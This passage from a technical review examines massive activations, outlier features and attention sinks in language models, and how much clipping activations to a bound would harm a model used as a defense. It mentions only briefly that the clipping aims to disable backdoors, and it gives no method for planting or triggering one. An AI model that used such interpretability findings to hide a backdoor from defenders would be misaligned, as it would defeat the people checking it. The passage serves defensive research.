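*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) reports measurements that fit that account of the layers. It compared the high-magnitude dimensions in the feed-forward blocks of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with the average magnitude on 100 prompts. The mean ratio was between 5 and 10 in most of the model's 24 layers, but about 41 in layer 2, 52 in layer 3 and 50 in layer 21. The highest single ratio was 233. These values are well below the ratio of 1,000 that Sun and colleagues use for hidden states, although that ratio is to the median rather than the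 average, so the two measures are not quite the same.

A smaller outlier can already be present in the input to the block that produces a massive activation. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines the normalized input to the block where massive activations begin in LLaMA-3.2-1B. In one example, the first token had a value of 8.8 in column 894 and magnitudes below 2 in every other column. The other four tokens had values between about −0.8 and 1.0 in column 894. The block's output reached magnitudes of about 400. Anyone clipping inside the layer would therefore have to treat the fairly modest 8.8 as part of the massive activation.

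Researchers have also traced the large activations to individual weights. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024) calls a very small number of unusually important parameters "super weights" and the rare, large activations they induce "super activations". In some models, a single parameter has this role, according to Apple's overview of its researchers' work. Activation clipping doesn't change super weights, which are fixed numbers in the model, but it can change the activations they produce.

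In LLaMA2-7B, the super weight and a massive activation appear to be parts of the same pathway. According to *Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression* (2026), the model's super weight is at row 2533 and column 7890 of an early down-projection, so it connects cell 7890 of the feed-forward block's intermediate list to column 2533 of the hidden state. Sun and colleagues found massive activations in two columns, one of which is column 2533. Mao and colleagues, who started from the activations, identified cell 7890 as one of two that dominate the block's large output.

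### Differences between model families

Raman and colleagues reported signed activation values for five models, averaged over 100 text samples. The activations below are all at the first token, in the early layers where they first appear.

| Model | Largest activation | Column | Second largest | Column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.2-3B | −328 | 588 | −303 | 1016 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | −301 | 788 | −275 | 1384 |
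| LLaMA2-13B | −1,211 | 4743 | −708 | 2100 |
| GPT-2 | −450 | 1591 | −389 | 506 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −9,057 | 458 | −5,757 | 2570 |

The largest activations differ so much between models that no single clipping bound in absolute units could suit them all. Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA3.1-8B are similar in size, but the largest activation in the Qwen model is 30 times greater. Activations in LLaMA2-70B can exceed 15,000. Some in Gemma 3 exceed 65,536, the limit of the 16-bit number format float16, and are recorded as infinity, so Owen and colleagues had to run that model in a 32-bit format.

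Owen and colleagues applied Sun and colleagues' criterion to 18 models with the BOS token included. They found massive activations in all of them except OLMo-2-7B, although an earlier 7B model in the same family had them. OLMo-2-7B may still have outlier features, or large activations that don't meet the criterion.

The survey also found exceptions to the flat plateau. In Gemma-2-2B and the Gemma 3 models, the largest magnitude tends to keep rising from layer to layer. Owen and colleagues suggest that this could be because these models normalize the output of each block as well as its input. In Falcon-2-11B, the largest magnitude rises in several steps through the middle layers. For such models, the range of clean activations at one layer would poorly predict the range at the next.

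In some model families, massive activations depend heavily on the BOS token. Sun and colleagues left it out of most of their experiments. When they added it, the affected columns and positions stayed the same in LLaMA2-7B and 13B, but some of Mixtral's massive activations moved to the BOS token. Owen and colleagues found massive activations in Gemma-7B and two Gemma 2 models only when the BOS token was present. The Gemma 3 models had them either way, but they were much smaller without the token. If a defender measured Gemma-7B's clean range without the token and then ran the model with it, the bounds would clip massive activations that were missing from the sample.

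Chat formatting can also move large values to another token. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) reports measurements on Qwen and on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight family. These are mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many feed-forward networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* found that a tiny subset of experts is especially important, and that many open models of this type have such "super experts".

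*Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* measures a super expert by the largest output of its down-projection. On raw text, every super expert peaked at the first position. With Qwen's chat template, which adds formatting tokens around each message, the Qwen experts peaked one position later, on the token that names the speaker's role, in all 232 inputs checked, regardless of content. In one version of Qwen adapted with a trained prefix, the peak outputs of all three super experts were below 1. Clean data for a chat model should therefore use the exact format in which the model will run, including any prefix.

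Ordinary fine-tuning seems to change massive activations less. Sun and colleagues found that massive activations in the chat versions of LLaMA2 and Mistral-7B had nearly the same values and positions as in the original models. In the chat version of Mixtral, however, they disappeared from the newline token.

Mao and colleagues examined three newer models: QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba; Ministral-3-3B from Mistral; and an 8B Llama model that DeepSeek trained on outputs of its R1 reasoning model. All three had a feed-forward block near the start with an output above 100. But the paper tests the block's output rather than the hidden state, and it requires a value to be only 10 times the median, not the 1,000 times in the original definition. The survey is good evidence that large activations persist in recent models, but weaker evidence that all of them would meet the original definition.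 We lack comparable measurements for the leading closed models because outside researchers can't inspect their hidden states.

### Cases that strain the definitions

In LLaMA2-7B, the first period in a text can have massive activations, while later periods have ordinary ones. In "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", only the first period has massive activations. If a newline comes before any period, the newline has them instead. The near-constant value therefore depends on a token's role in the text, which can't be identified from the token or its position number. Similarly, in LLaMA2-70B, a numeral such as "2" has massive activations only in certain contexts, such as dates.

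This makes averages over a token type misleading. Suppose the first period in a text has an activation of 800 in some column and every later period has 0. If the bound is the mean plus three standard deviations, then with 10 periods it is 800 and clips nothing. With 100 periods, it is about 247 and removes more than two thirds of a normal activation.

Text length can also affect whether a column with massive activations counts as an outlier feature. "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." has about eight tokens, and two of them have massive activations in LLaMA2-7B. A column that is large at both of those tokens exceeds 6 at a quarter of the positions and in most layers, so it would count as an outlier feature on this text alone, but not on a long document. The finding that the two groups of columns don't overlap therefore depends partly on using long sequences.

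In some models, the same columns seem to belong to both groups. *From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) shows a GPT-2 model in which certain columns are large at every token position and most extreme at the first. A clipping bound wide enough for the first token would leave a lot of room at every other position, even though the values there are also unusually large.

LLaDA-8B is also hard to classify. It is a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens over several rounds instead of always predicting the next one. According to *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), a single column stays large at every position, up to five times as large as the next outlier. It is as widespread as an outlier feature, but the paper compares it to a constant bias, which is how Sun and colleagues describe massive activations. The paper found no single dominant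 column in Llama-3.1-8B, which agrees with Raman and colleagues' figures, where that model's two largest activations are close in size.

Because the criterion for massive activations uses a ratio to the median, a model can still meet it after its largest activation has shrunk considerably. Owen and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter Llama-style model in the usual way and again with a method that limits the spread of its weights. The largest activation fell from 1,416 to 235, but the median also fell, from 0.8 to 0.2. The new ratio was about 1,175, so the second model still had massive activations by definition. A fixed bound of 300 would have heavily clipped the first model's largest activation and left the second model unchanged.

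Kaul and colleagues avoid thresholds by measuring kurtosis, which shows how far a few extreme values dominate a set of numbers. For a row $x$ with mean $\mu$, it is

$$\mathrm{Kurt}(x) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_i\big[(x_i-\mu)^4\big]}{\big(\mathbb{E}_i\big[(x_i-\mu)^2\big]\big)^2},$$

where $\mathbb{E}_i$ is the average over columns. Numbers that follow a bell curve have a kurtosis of about 3. The measure is useful for comparing models, but it says little about where to set a bound. Take a row of 4,096 activations that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and replace one of them with 300. The kurtosis is about 3,700. With 30,000 in that cell instead, it is about 4,100, barely higher for an activation a hundred times as large.

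## What the large activations do and why models form them

Massive activations usually occur at tokens that also serve as attention sinks, which receive a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. Kaul and colleagues found, for example, that the first token in GPT2-Medium receives 52% of all attention. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports sinks in models for text, images and combinations of the two. A massive activation can turn a token into a sink by making its keys and values nearly the same in every text. Attention to the sink then adds a nearly constant term to the model's computation, and a clipping bound that removes the activation can also remove that term.

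### From a massive activation to a constant term

Massive activations first take effect during normalization. In LLaMA2-13B, the first token's row has 5,120 activations, two of which average about −1,278 and −788. Those two alone give the row a root mean square of about 21. Normalization divides every activation by this value, so before the learned gains are applied, the two become about −61 and −38, and an activation of typical size, 0.4, becomes 0.02. The other 5,118 activations, which hold any information about the token itself, almost disappear from the normalized copy that enters the next block.

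Doubling both massive activations would barely change the −61 and −38, so their exact size matters little once they dominate the row. By the same arithmetic, a bound of 500 would change the pair to about −51 and −51, but the pair would still point in a similar direction. A bound of 5 would let the rest of the row dominate.

Different tokens with massive activations end up with almost the same normalized row, because the values in the affected columns keep nearly fixed ratios to one another. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reports that in Llama 2 7B, these tokens' rows varied before the block that creates the massive activations, but had pairwise cosine similarities close to 1 after it.

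Each head computes a token's key by multiplying its normalized activation vector by a weight matrix. If only one or two entries in the vector are large, the key is close to a fixed combination of one or two rows of that matrix, whatever the text. In many heads, the queries of other tokens match this fixed key better than they match ordinary keys. Sun and colleagues found that attention scores between ordinary tokens were often negative, while scores with the massive-activation tokens were slightly positive. Softmax magnifies this gap, so if a token's score is 1 with a massive-activation token and −4 with each of 50 other tokens, the massive-activation token receives about 75% of the attention.

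The last step concerns the values. If $S$ is the set of sink tokens, the attention output $o_t$ at token $t$ has two parts:

$$o_t = \underbrace{\sum_{j\in S} a_{tj}\,v_j}_{\text{sinks}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{j\notin S} a_{tj}\,v_j}_{\text{other tokens}} ,$$

where $a_{tj}$ is the attention weight that token $t$ gives to token $j$, and $v_j$ is token $j$'s value. Sun and colleagues computed both parts for "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." in LLaMA2-7B, where the sinks are "Summer" and the first period. The sinks' part was nearly identical across tokens. It was also very similar across four other prompts at each of the three layers they examined. It therefore works like a bias, a constant that a layer adds regardless of its input. But the model doesn't store this constant as a separate weight. It recomputes the constant for each text from the massive activations.

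### Why a head benefits from a sink

An attention head can't switch off, because its attention weights must add up to one. For example, a head that links each closing bracket to its opening bracket has nothing to link in a sentence without brackets. Spreading its attention evenly would add an arbitrary mixture of values to the hidden state, whereas placing nearly all of it on one token, called a sink, adds a predictable constant. Kaul and colleagues argue that the first token usually has this role because it is the only one that every other token can attend to. When they let the first ten tokens attend to one another in both directions, the fifth token became the sink.

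They tested the explanation by adding 1 to the denominator of the softmax:

$$\mathrm{softmax\text{-}1}(x_i) = \frac{e^{x_i}}{1+\sum_j e^{x_j}} .$$

The attention weights can now add up to less than one, so a head can attend to almost nothing. In a small GPT-2 model, this change reduced the first token's share of attention from 46% to 4% without hurting performance.

Some heads use the sink only part of the time. Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, examined induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. On ordinary text, three such heads in GPT-2 placed 79% to 97% of their attention on the BOS token. When the input contained a repeated random sequence, induction heads placed 84% to 93% of their attention on the matching place in the first copy. Removing the sink could therefore disturb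 an induction head on ordinary text, where it would otherwise contribute little.

But the sum-to-one rule doesn't fully explain sinks. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* describes experiments with seven-billion-parameter Llama-style models, each trained from scratch on about 100 billion tokens with one design choice changed. One model kept ordinary softmax but was trained only on predictions at position 1,024 or later. Its sink ratio, which measures how common sinks are, was 13%, compared with 46% in the standard model. The paper concludes that sinks mainly help certain heads concentrate on nearby words, and that training on short contexts encourages this.

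### How massive activations arise

Shi and colleagues investigated why massive activations appear at layer 7 in Qwen3-4B. The normalization before that layer's feed-forward block has large gains in certain columns, and the first token's row is strongest in those columns. That row therefore enters the block much larger than the other rows, and the block amplifies it further. The researchers conclude that the feed-forward weights are the main source of the massive activations and that normalization regulates their size.

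*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* explains why the block amplifies so few tokens. At the tokens in question, SiLU leaves its input nearly unchanged, so the block multiplies two weighted sums of the same row. For an affected column $k$, the result is approximately

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x)_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s^{\top}x)^2 ,$$

where $x$ is the normalized row, $s$ is a direction of length 1 and $\lambda_k$ is a number with a large magnitude. Doubling the row's component along $s$ quadruples the output. The affected columns share almost the same $s$, which explains why they spike together and in fixed ratios.

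The first token can attend only to itself, so each early attention block applies the same linear map to it in every text. These maps turn its row toward $s$. Periods and newlines attend mostly to themselves in the early layers, and their rows change in a similar way. Sun and colleagues suggest that models can store a constant at such tokens with little loss of information, because every sequence has a first token and delimiters carry little meaning.

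Large activations often come from a single amplifying layer, but they don't have to. Qwen2.5 7B has two amplifying blocks. In the seven-billion-parameter experiments, the largest activation was 3,818 with the usual gated feed-forward block and 3,369 with an older, ungated one. It was still 688 when each feed-forward block was replaced with a single linear layer, and 637 when each was replaced with attention blocks. In the last two models, the activations built up gradually over many layers.

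McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, followed the process through training, using models of 51 to 380 million parameters that they trained themselves and saved checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open models. The affected columns depended on the random seed. Three training runs of Pythia-410m had none of their top three columns in common, although in the run they followed closely the columns had settled by about step 4,000 of 143,000. A defender therefore can't copy column-specific bounds from one model to another, even one with the same design.

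During training, massive activations typically grow, peak and then level off or decline. The optimizer strengthens the weights that feed them, while weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, opposes the growth. In the 51-million-parameter model, the peak was roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay, so quadrupling the decay roughly halved the peak. Consistent with this pattern, turning weight decay off in the larger experiments raised the largest activation from 3,818 to 12,275. Perplexity got slightly worse, so the size of a massive activation is a poor guide to how much it helps the model.

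During training of Pythia-410m, the top three columns' share of the sink token's squared length rose from 55% at step 16,000 to 99% at the end. At step 16,000, zeroing any one of the surviving columns lowered attention to the sink by at most 0.015, but zeroing the top three together lowered it by 0.08. A test that caps one column at a time could therefore underestimate the columns' combined effect.

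Large activations may also stabilize training. Every token that attends to the sink sends a gradient, the signal that training uses to adjust the weights, back through it. Chen and others proposed that the sink's size keeps this accumulated signal in check. As McClendon and colleagues present the argument, for a row $x$,

$$\lVert g_x\rVert \le \frac{\lVert\gamma\rVert_\infty\,\lVert g_y\rVert}{\mathrm{rms}(x)} ,$$

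where $g_y$ is the gradient at the output of the normalization, $g_x$ is the gradient at its input, $\gamma$ is the list of gains and $\mathrm{rms}(x)$ is the row's root mean square. Doubling the size of the row halves the limit. When they zeroed large columns one at a time, the product of $\lVert g_x\rVert$ and $\mathrm{rms}(x)$ stayed between 0.89 and 0.95, as the theory predicts. But gradients matter only during training. If regulating them were the only function of massive activations, zeroing them in the finished LLaMA2-7B would have done no harm.

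### Whether massive activations cause attention sinks

Shi and colleagues argue that sinks are a consequence of massive activations. Just before attention in the layers after the activations appear, they zeroed the columns of the first token's row that have the largest normalization gains. This weakened the sink but didn't eliminate it. Their argument fits less well with their observation that a sink is already visible in layer 7, where attention runs before the feed-forward block has produced the massive activation. They attribute this early sink to a fixed direction that the row already has by then.

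Li tested this more directly by fixing the three columns with the largest activations at zero or at a median value throughout the model. In Llama-3-8B, the average attention to the BOS token fell from 0.675 to 0.049, and the freed attention spread over many other tokens. Fixing three random columns had almost no effect. In GPT-2, however, attention to the BOS token stayed at about 0.55 when the largest columns were fixed, and in Pythia-410m it rose from 0.640 to 0.713.

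Prediction became much worse in all three models, so the columns must do something important in GPT-2 and Pythia besides maintaining the sink. Li attributes the difference to architecture, since Llama uses RMSNorm and the other two use LayerNorm. The evidence for that explanation is weak because the models also differ in size and training data, and the test used only eight sequences.

The strongest evidence that the two phenomena are separable comes from the seven-billion-parameter experiments in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*:

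| Change to the standard model | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization of each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Same, but with input normalization only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Dynamic Tanh in place of normalization | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Learning only from positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
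| A learned gate on each head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| A learned gate on each output channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |

Changing the normalization greatly reduced the largest activations but left many attention sinks in place. Training only on later positions produced fewer sinks and an activation ten times as large. McClendon and colleagues describe a related result by Chen and others, who weakened the gradients flowing through the values and found that sinks persisted without massive activations.

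These results are compatible with Li's because a model can learn to form sinks in another way during training, while the weights of a finished model may already depend on massive activations. Defenders usually have a finished model, so Li's result is more relevant to them. It implies that a tight bound could remove most of the sink in a Llama-type model but leave it intact in some others.

### Outlier features at every token

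Outlier features, the columns with large values at many tokens, seem to have a partly different cause. Kaul and colleagues attribute them mainly to Adam, the most common optimizer for language models. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and uses them to set the size of that weight's updates. They suspected that this per-weight scaling lets the weights that feed particular columns grow unusually large. Their alternative, OrthoAdam, applies a fixed random rotation to the gradients, computes the averages from the rotated gradients, and rotates the resulting update back.

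The table compares models with 130 million parameters trained using softmax-1, OrthoAdam, both or neither. It gives the average kurtosis of their hidden states, which is about 3 when no column has unusually large values.

| Training | GPT-2, first token | GPT-2, other tokens | Llama 2 design, first token | Llama 2 design, other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 514.9 | 141.5 | 435.0 | 170.0 |
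| Softmax-1 | 175.4 | 144.2 | 208.2 | 181.2 |
| OrthoAdam | 446.4 | 20.2 | 435.8 | 169.5 |
| Both | 10.1 | 7.3 | 4.2 | 6.9 |

In GPT-2, the two causes are fairly separate. Softmax-1 removed the sink and weakened the first token's outliers but not those of other tokens, while OrthoAdam did roughly the opposite. In the Llama 2 design, OrthoAdam had no effect unless combined with softmax-1. The claim that the two phenomena are unrelated therefore holds better for GPT-2 than for Llama 2.

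Besides Adam, the type of gain in the normalization layers matters. All the models in the table have a single gain for the whole row in each of these layers. In a shorter set of GPT-2 runs, the combined method gave a kurtosis of 3.0 with a single gain but 381 with a separate gain for each column, as in standard RMSNorm. The optimizer also affects massive activations. McClendon and colleagues found that, without Adam's rescaling, the gradients that sustain the largest columns in Pythia would be too weak to offset weight decay.

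### Models trained without large activations

If a model's clean activations stayed within a narrow range, a defender could set tight bounds without cutting natural outliers. Sun and colleagues tried to remove the need for massive activations by giving each head an extra key $k'$ and value $v'$, both learned in training:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V;k',v') = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,[K^{T}\;\,k']}{\sqrt{d}}\right)\begin{bmatrix}V\\ v'^{T}\end{bmatrix} .$$

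The extra key-value pair acts as an attention sink without taking up a token in the text. In a small GPT-2 trained on about two billion tokens, most attention went to the extra key, massive activations disappeared, and perplexity matched that of the standard model. Three other designs failed to remove massive activations, including one that fixed the extra key and value at zero, which is equivalent to softmax-1, and one that added a learned constant to the attention output. In this model, neither a place for unused attention nor a constant output was enough on its own to remove them.

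Owen and colleagues tested the extra keys and values with more data, using a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 trained on 50 billion tokens and a one-billion-parameter Llama-style model trained on 100 billion. They concluded that the method works only for some models. They also tried Target Variance Rescaling, which rescales the weights to control extreme values. Combining this rescaling with extra keys and values, or with Dynamic Tanh, reduced massive activations while preserving performance on reasoning and question-answering benchmarks.

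Dynamic Tanh replaces each normalization layer with an S-shaped function that acts on each number separately and levels off at both ends. In effect, this softly clips the input to each block, but the model is trained with the limit already in place. A large activation no longer shrinks the rest of its row, so producing one has little benefit. In the seven-billion-parameter experiments, Dynamic Tanh reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 153 without increasing perplexity.

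Adding normalization to each block's output also worked in those experiments, but Google's Gemma 3 models do this and still have some of the largest activations recorded. Presumably, the learned gains in the added normalization layers can make the values large again.

Gated attention multiplies the attention output by a gate, a value computed from the current hidden state, so the model can turn down an idle head without a sink. Using a separate gate for each head or output channel nearly eliminated sinks and reduced the largest activation to about 200, again without raising perplexity. A single gate shared by all heads at a token was less effective, with a sink ratio of 31.2%. Gates with fixed values left activations of around 1,800 or more, so the benefit depends on adjusting the gate to the text.

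Even an activation of 200 could make a bound too loose if most others were below one. Kaul and colleagues narrowed this gap by combining softmax-1, OrthoAdam and a single normalization gain. In a GPT-2 model with 1.4 billion parameters, the average maximum at the first token fell from 56,798 to 182, and perplexity went from 13.4 to 13.3. Kurtosis fell from 1,657 to 3.1, which suggests that the activations roughly follow a bell curve. The largest of about 2,000 such numbers is typically only three or four times their standard deviation, so 182 would be unremarkable in that model. A bound just above the clean range would then be fairly close to ordinary activations at every token.

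These experiments measured activation size and language performance, but didn't test whether clipping then disables a backdoor. They also used far less training data than commercial models do. A defender can't easily apply the methods to an existing model, because they change training from the start. Su and colleagues list lightweight ways to adapt pretrained models as an open problem in research on sinks.

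## What is lost when natural outliers are clipped

Zeroing a few natural outliers can ruin a trained language model, while replacing them with their average values usually changes almost nothing. Far fewer experiments have clipped them to a bound. Zeroing approximates clipping to a very tight bound, so it indicates how much harm clipping could do, but not how low the bound can go before a model begins to fail.

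### Zeroing massive activations and replacing them with their means

Sun and colleagues edited the hidden state of LLaMA2-7B at the output of layer 2, where its massive activations first appear, and let the remaining layers run as usual. They did the same at layer 4 of LLaMA2-13B. They then measured perplexity on three text datasets (WikiText, C4 and PG-19) and average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests.

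| Model and edit | WikiText | C4 | PG-19 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, unaltered | 5.47 | 7.85 | 8.57 | 68.95% |
| LLaMA2-7B, set to zero | infinite | infinite | infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA2-7B, set to mean | 5.47 | 7.86 | 8.59 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B, unaltered | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B, set to zero | 5,729 | 5,526 | 4,759 | 37.50% |
| LLaMA2-13B, set to mean | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.92% |

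Random guessing would average about 40% on these tests, since three offer two answers and the other two usually offer four. Zeroing four activations therefore left LLaMA2-7B no better than chance. As a control, the researchers zeroed four activations of roughly median size, and performance didn't drop.

The means came from 100 sequences of other text, so they contained no information about the model's input. Evidently the model works only if these activations are large, but they don't have to vary with the input. A bound slightly below their normal values would therefore probably do little harm. But the experiment tested no values between zero and the mean, so we can't predict from it what a much lower bound would do. A bound of 1,000, for example, would cut the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B to about 39% of its normal size and the second largest to about 66%.

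Owen and colleagues ran the same comparison on 17 models that have massive activations, with the BOS token included. They used one set of means for the first position and another for all later positions. Replacing the activations with these means kept WikiText perplexity within 0.02 of its original value in every model, while the effect of zeroing them varied widely between models.

| Model | WikiText perplexity, unaltered | Massive activations zeroed |
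|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 2.76 × 10²⁴ |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4.99 | 26,200,000 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 |
| OLMo-7B-0724 | 7.14 | 15,550 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 9.07 | 6,249 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.88 | 172 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 102 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 9.79 | 10.21 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 |
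| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 |

GPT-2 and Phi-2, which the table omits, also changed by less than 1%. A model that gave equal probability to every token in Mistral's vocabulary of about 33,000 would have a perplexity of about 33,000. The altered model's perplexity of 26 million is far worse because it concentrated probability on wrong tokens.

A model's family and size don't reliably predict how much zeroing will harm it. Zeroing multiplied the perplexity of Gemma-3-4B by 25, but raised that of the smaller Gemma-3-1B by only 4% and that of the larger Gemma-3-12B by less than 1%. The harm also depends on the type of text. On the books in PG-19, the perplexity of Gemma-3-1B rose by 27%. A defender would have to test each model on more than one kind of text.

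Owen and colleagues found no clear indicator of which models would fail after zeroing, only a weak pattern. Zeroing tended to do the most harm in models whose largest activations rose sharply in the first few layers, stayed flat and then fell sharply at the end, as in LLaMA-2-7B. It did little harm in Falcon-2-11B, where the largest activation grows in several steps. Gemma-7B is an exception, since its largest activation spikes in the last layer and zeroing still ruined the model.

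The experiment's design may explain part of this pattern. Both teams zeroed massive activations only where they first appeared. In a model like Falcon-2-11B, later layers add further large amounts, which could partly restore what the edit removed. A clipping defense would normally act at every layer and cut those additions too, so it may do more harm than the small losses in the lower half of the table suggest.

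### Removing the spike before or after it spreads

Raman and colleagues also tested mean replacement, but they replaced each massive activation with the mean of the whole grid that contained it, while Sun and colleagues used the activation's own mean. Most values in such a grid are small and can have either sign, so the grid's mean is close to zero. Replacing an activation with it is therefore almost the same as zeroing, and the results were similar. When they edited the output of the feed-forward block in LLaMA3.2-3B, WikiText perplexity rose from 5.6 to 1.12 million with the grid's mean and to 1.14 million with zero.

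They made these edits in the feed-forward block both just before the down-projection, where the massive activation is still a single spike, and just after it. The table gives WikiText perplexity with zeroing.

| Model | Unaltered | Zeroed before the down-projection | Zeroed after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.2-3B | 5.57 | 6.24 | 1,138,151 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 6.94 | 7.15 | 21,601 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 4.36 | 4.37 | 1,309,212 |
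| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.52 | 6.64 | 71,836 |

GPT-2 was again an exception. Its perplexity rose only from 14.80 to 14.91 when they zeroed the massive activations after the down-projection.

The contrast is surprising because both edits remove the massive activations. According to Raman and colleagues, removing the spike stops them from forming in the block's output or traveling along the residual connection. A likely explanation, which they didn't test, is that the spike affects every column of the output, not just the two where the result is largest. Suppose a spike of 500 is multiplied by weights of 0.66, 0.60, 0.02 and −0.03, contributing 330, 300, 10 and −15 to four columns. Removing the spike removes all four contributions and leaves a row much like an ordinary token's. Zeroing the two largest outputs leaves the 10 and the −15, which then dominate the row after normalization, so the next block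 receives a row that resembles neither an ordinary token's nor a normal attention sink's.

If this explanation is right, a clipping defense would do less harm inside the feed-forward block than on the hidden state. But other experiments suggest that models depend on massive activations, so it is hard to see how one could work almost normally without them. In LLaMA2-13B, replacing the spike with the grid's mean left perplexity at 4.355, the same as the unaltered model to three decimal places. Removing the first token's massive activations from nearly every layer should have changed perplexity at least slightly, so the result needs replication before a defender relies on it. It also holds less well on other text, since zeroing the spike in LLaMA3.2-3B raised perplexity on C4 from 10.8 to 14.8.

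### Removing whole columns

A bound on a column of the hidden state applies to every token, so experiments that remove whole columns are also relevant. When Dettmers and colleagues set outlier features to zero before the attention layers, each token's largest attention weight fell from an average of about 40% to about 20%, making attention much less focused. In a second test, they removed the features and passed the altered hidden states through the rest of the model. Perplexity rose by 600% to 1,000%, although they had removed at most seven columns. Removing seven random columns raised perplexity by only 0.1%.

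This damage is serious, but a defender might avoid it with a looser bound. An outlier feature can have magnitudes as low as 6, so a bound of 50 could leave such a feature intact while cutting the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B by 98%.

Li's experiment on attention sinks also removed the outliers at every token and layer, by setting the three columns with the largest activations to zero or a median value. The paper calls this "clamping", but it differs from clipping because it overwrites every value in those columns, including ordinary ones. The change raised cross-entropy, which is the logarithm of perplexity.

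| Model | Cross-entropy before | After | Approximate perplexity before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.8 | 8.3 | 45 | 4,000 |
| Pythia-410m | 3.4 | 9.2 | 30 | 9,900 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.2 | 14.1 | 25 | 1,300,000 |

Fixing three random columns raised cross-entropy by at most 0.18, a 20% rise in perplexity. The test used only eight sequences, but the effect is far too large to be due to the small sample.

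The GPT-2 result is the most informative for a clipping defense. Owen et al. and Raman et al. both found that zeroing GPT-2's massive activations where they first appear does almost no harm, but the model failed when Li removed the columns at every token and layer. Some of the added damage probably comes from editing tokens after the first, since the columns with the most extreme values at GPT-2's first token can also be large at every other position. Repeating the edit in every layer also prevents the model from rebuilding the activations. A defense that bounds each column at every token and layer is closer to Li's experiment than to the single edits, although it would leave values within the bounds unchanged.

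### Clipping to a bound

Research on quantization provides the most direct tests of clipping. In *What Makes Quantization for Large Language Models Hard?*, Gong, Liu and colleagues (2024) clipped each matrix of values in BLOOM and LLaMA models at $k$ standard deviations above its mean, with $k$ = 3, 5 and 10. They measured perplexity on WikiText-2 and C4, and accuracy on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage. Even at the tightest setting, $k$ = 3, clipping changed fewer than 0.1% of values on average, yet performance fell severely. The LLaMA models seemed more vulnerable than the BLOOM models.

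The LLaMA2-7B hidden state that Sun and colleagues measured helps explain how clipping so few values can do so much harm. It contains about 40,000 values, and four massive activations raise their standard deviation to about 16. Clipping at ten standard deviations, or about 160, would change only those four activations, which are 0.01% of the values, but it would cut the largest from 2,622 to about 160.

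The result may overstate the harm from clipping activations alone, because the test may have altered weights too. Gong and colleagues altered both in the preceding experiment and don't specify whether they did the same in the clipping test. Large weights can also be important, so altering them could account for some of the damage.

In the earlier experiment, researchers added random noise with the same overall size as the error from 8-bit quantization. Noise proportional to the size of each value did the least damage, while noise that was greatest on the smallest values almost destroyed performance. The model can therefore tolerate fairly large errors in large values, which is consistent with mean replacement being harmless. But clipping can remove more than 90% of a massive activation, a much larger error than the noise introduced.

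In one experiment in *Outlier Suppression*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2022) clipped BERT's activations at a series of bounds on QNLI, the task of deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. They clipped the output of the normalization layer after each attention block, where the largest outliers are negative and reach about −60. BERT normalizes the sum of a block's input and output and passes the result to the next block and the next residual connection, so clipping it is fairly close to clipping a hidden state. For each bound, they reported accuracy, along with the share of tokens affected in two of BERT's twelve layers.

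| Lower bound | Accuracy | Tokens clipped, second layer | Tokens clipped, sixth layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.84% | 0% | 0% |
| −60 | 91.67% | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| −50 | 91.43% | 10.7% | 3.9% |
| −45 | 91.25% | 16.2% | 3.9% |
| −40 | 90.28% | 23.1% | 3.9% |
| −35 | 85.54% | 29.4% | 3.9% |
| −30 | 78.36% | 36.7% | 3.9% |
| −25 | 72.73% | 42.4% | 6.6% |
| −20 | 72.52% | 47.6% | 13.5% |

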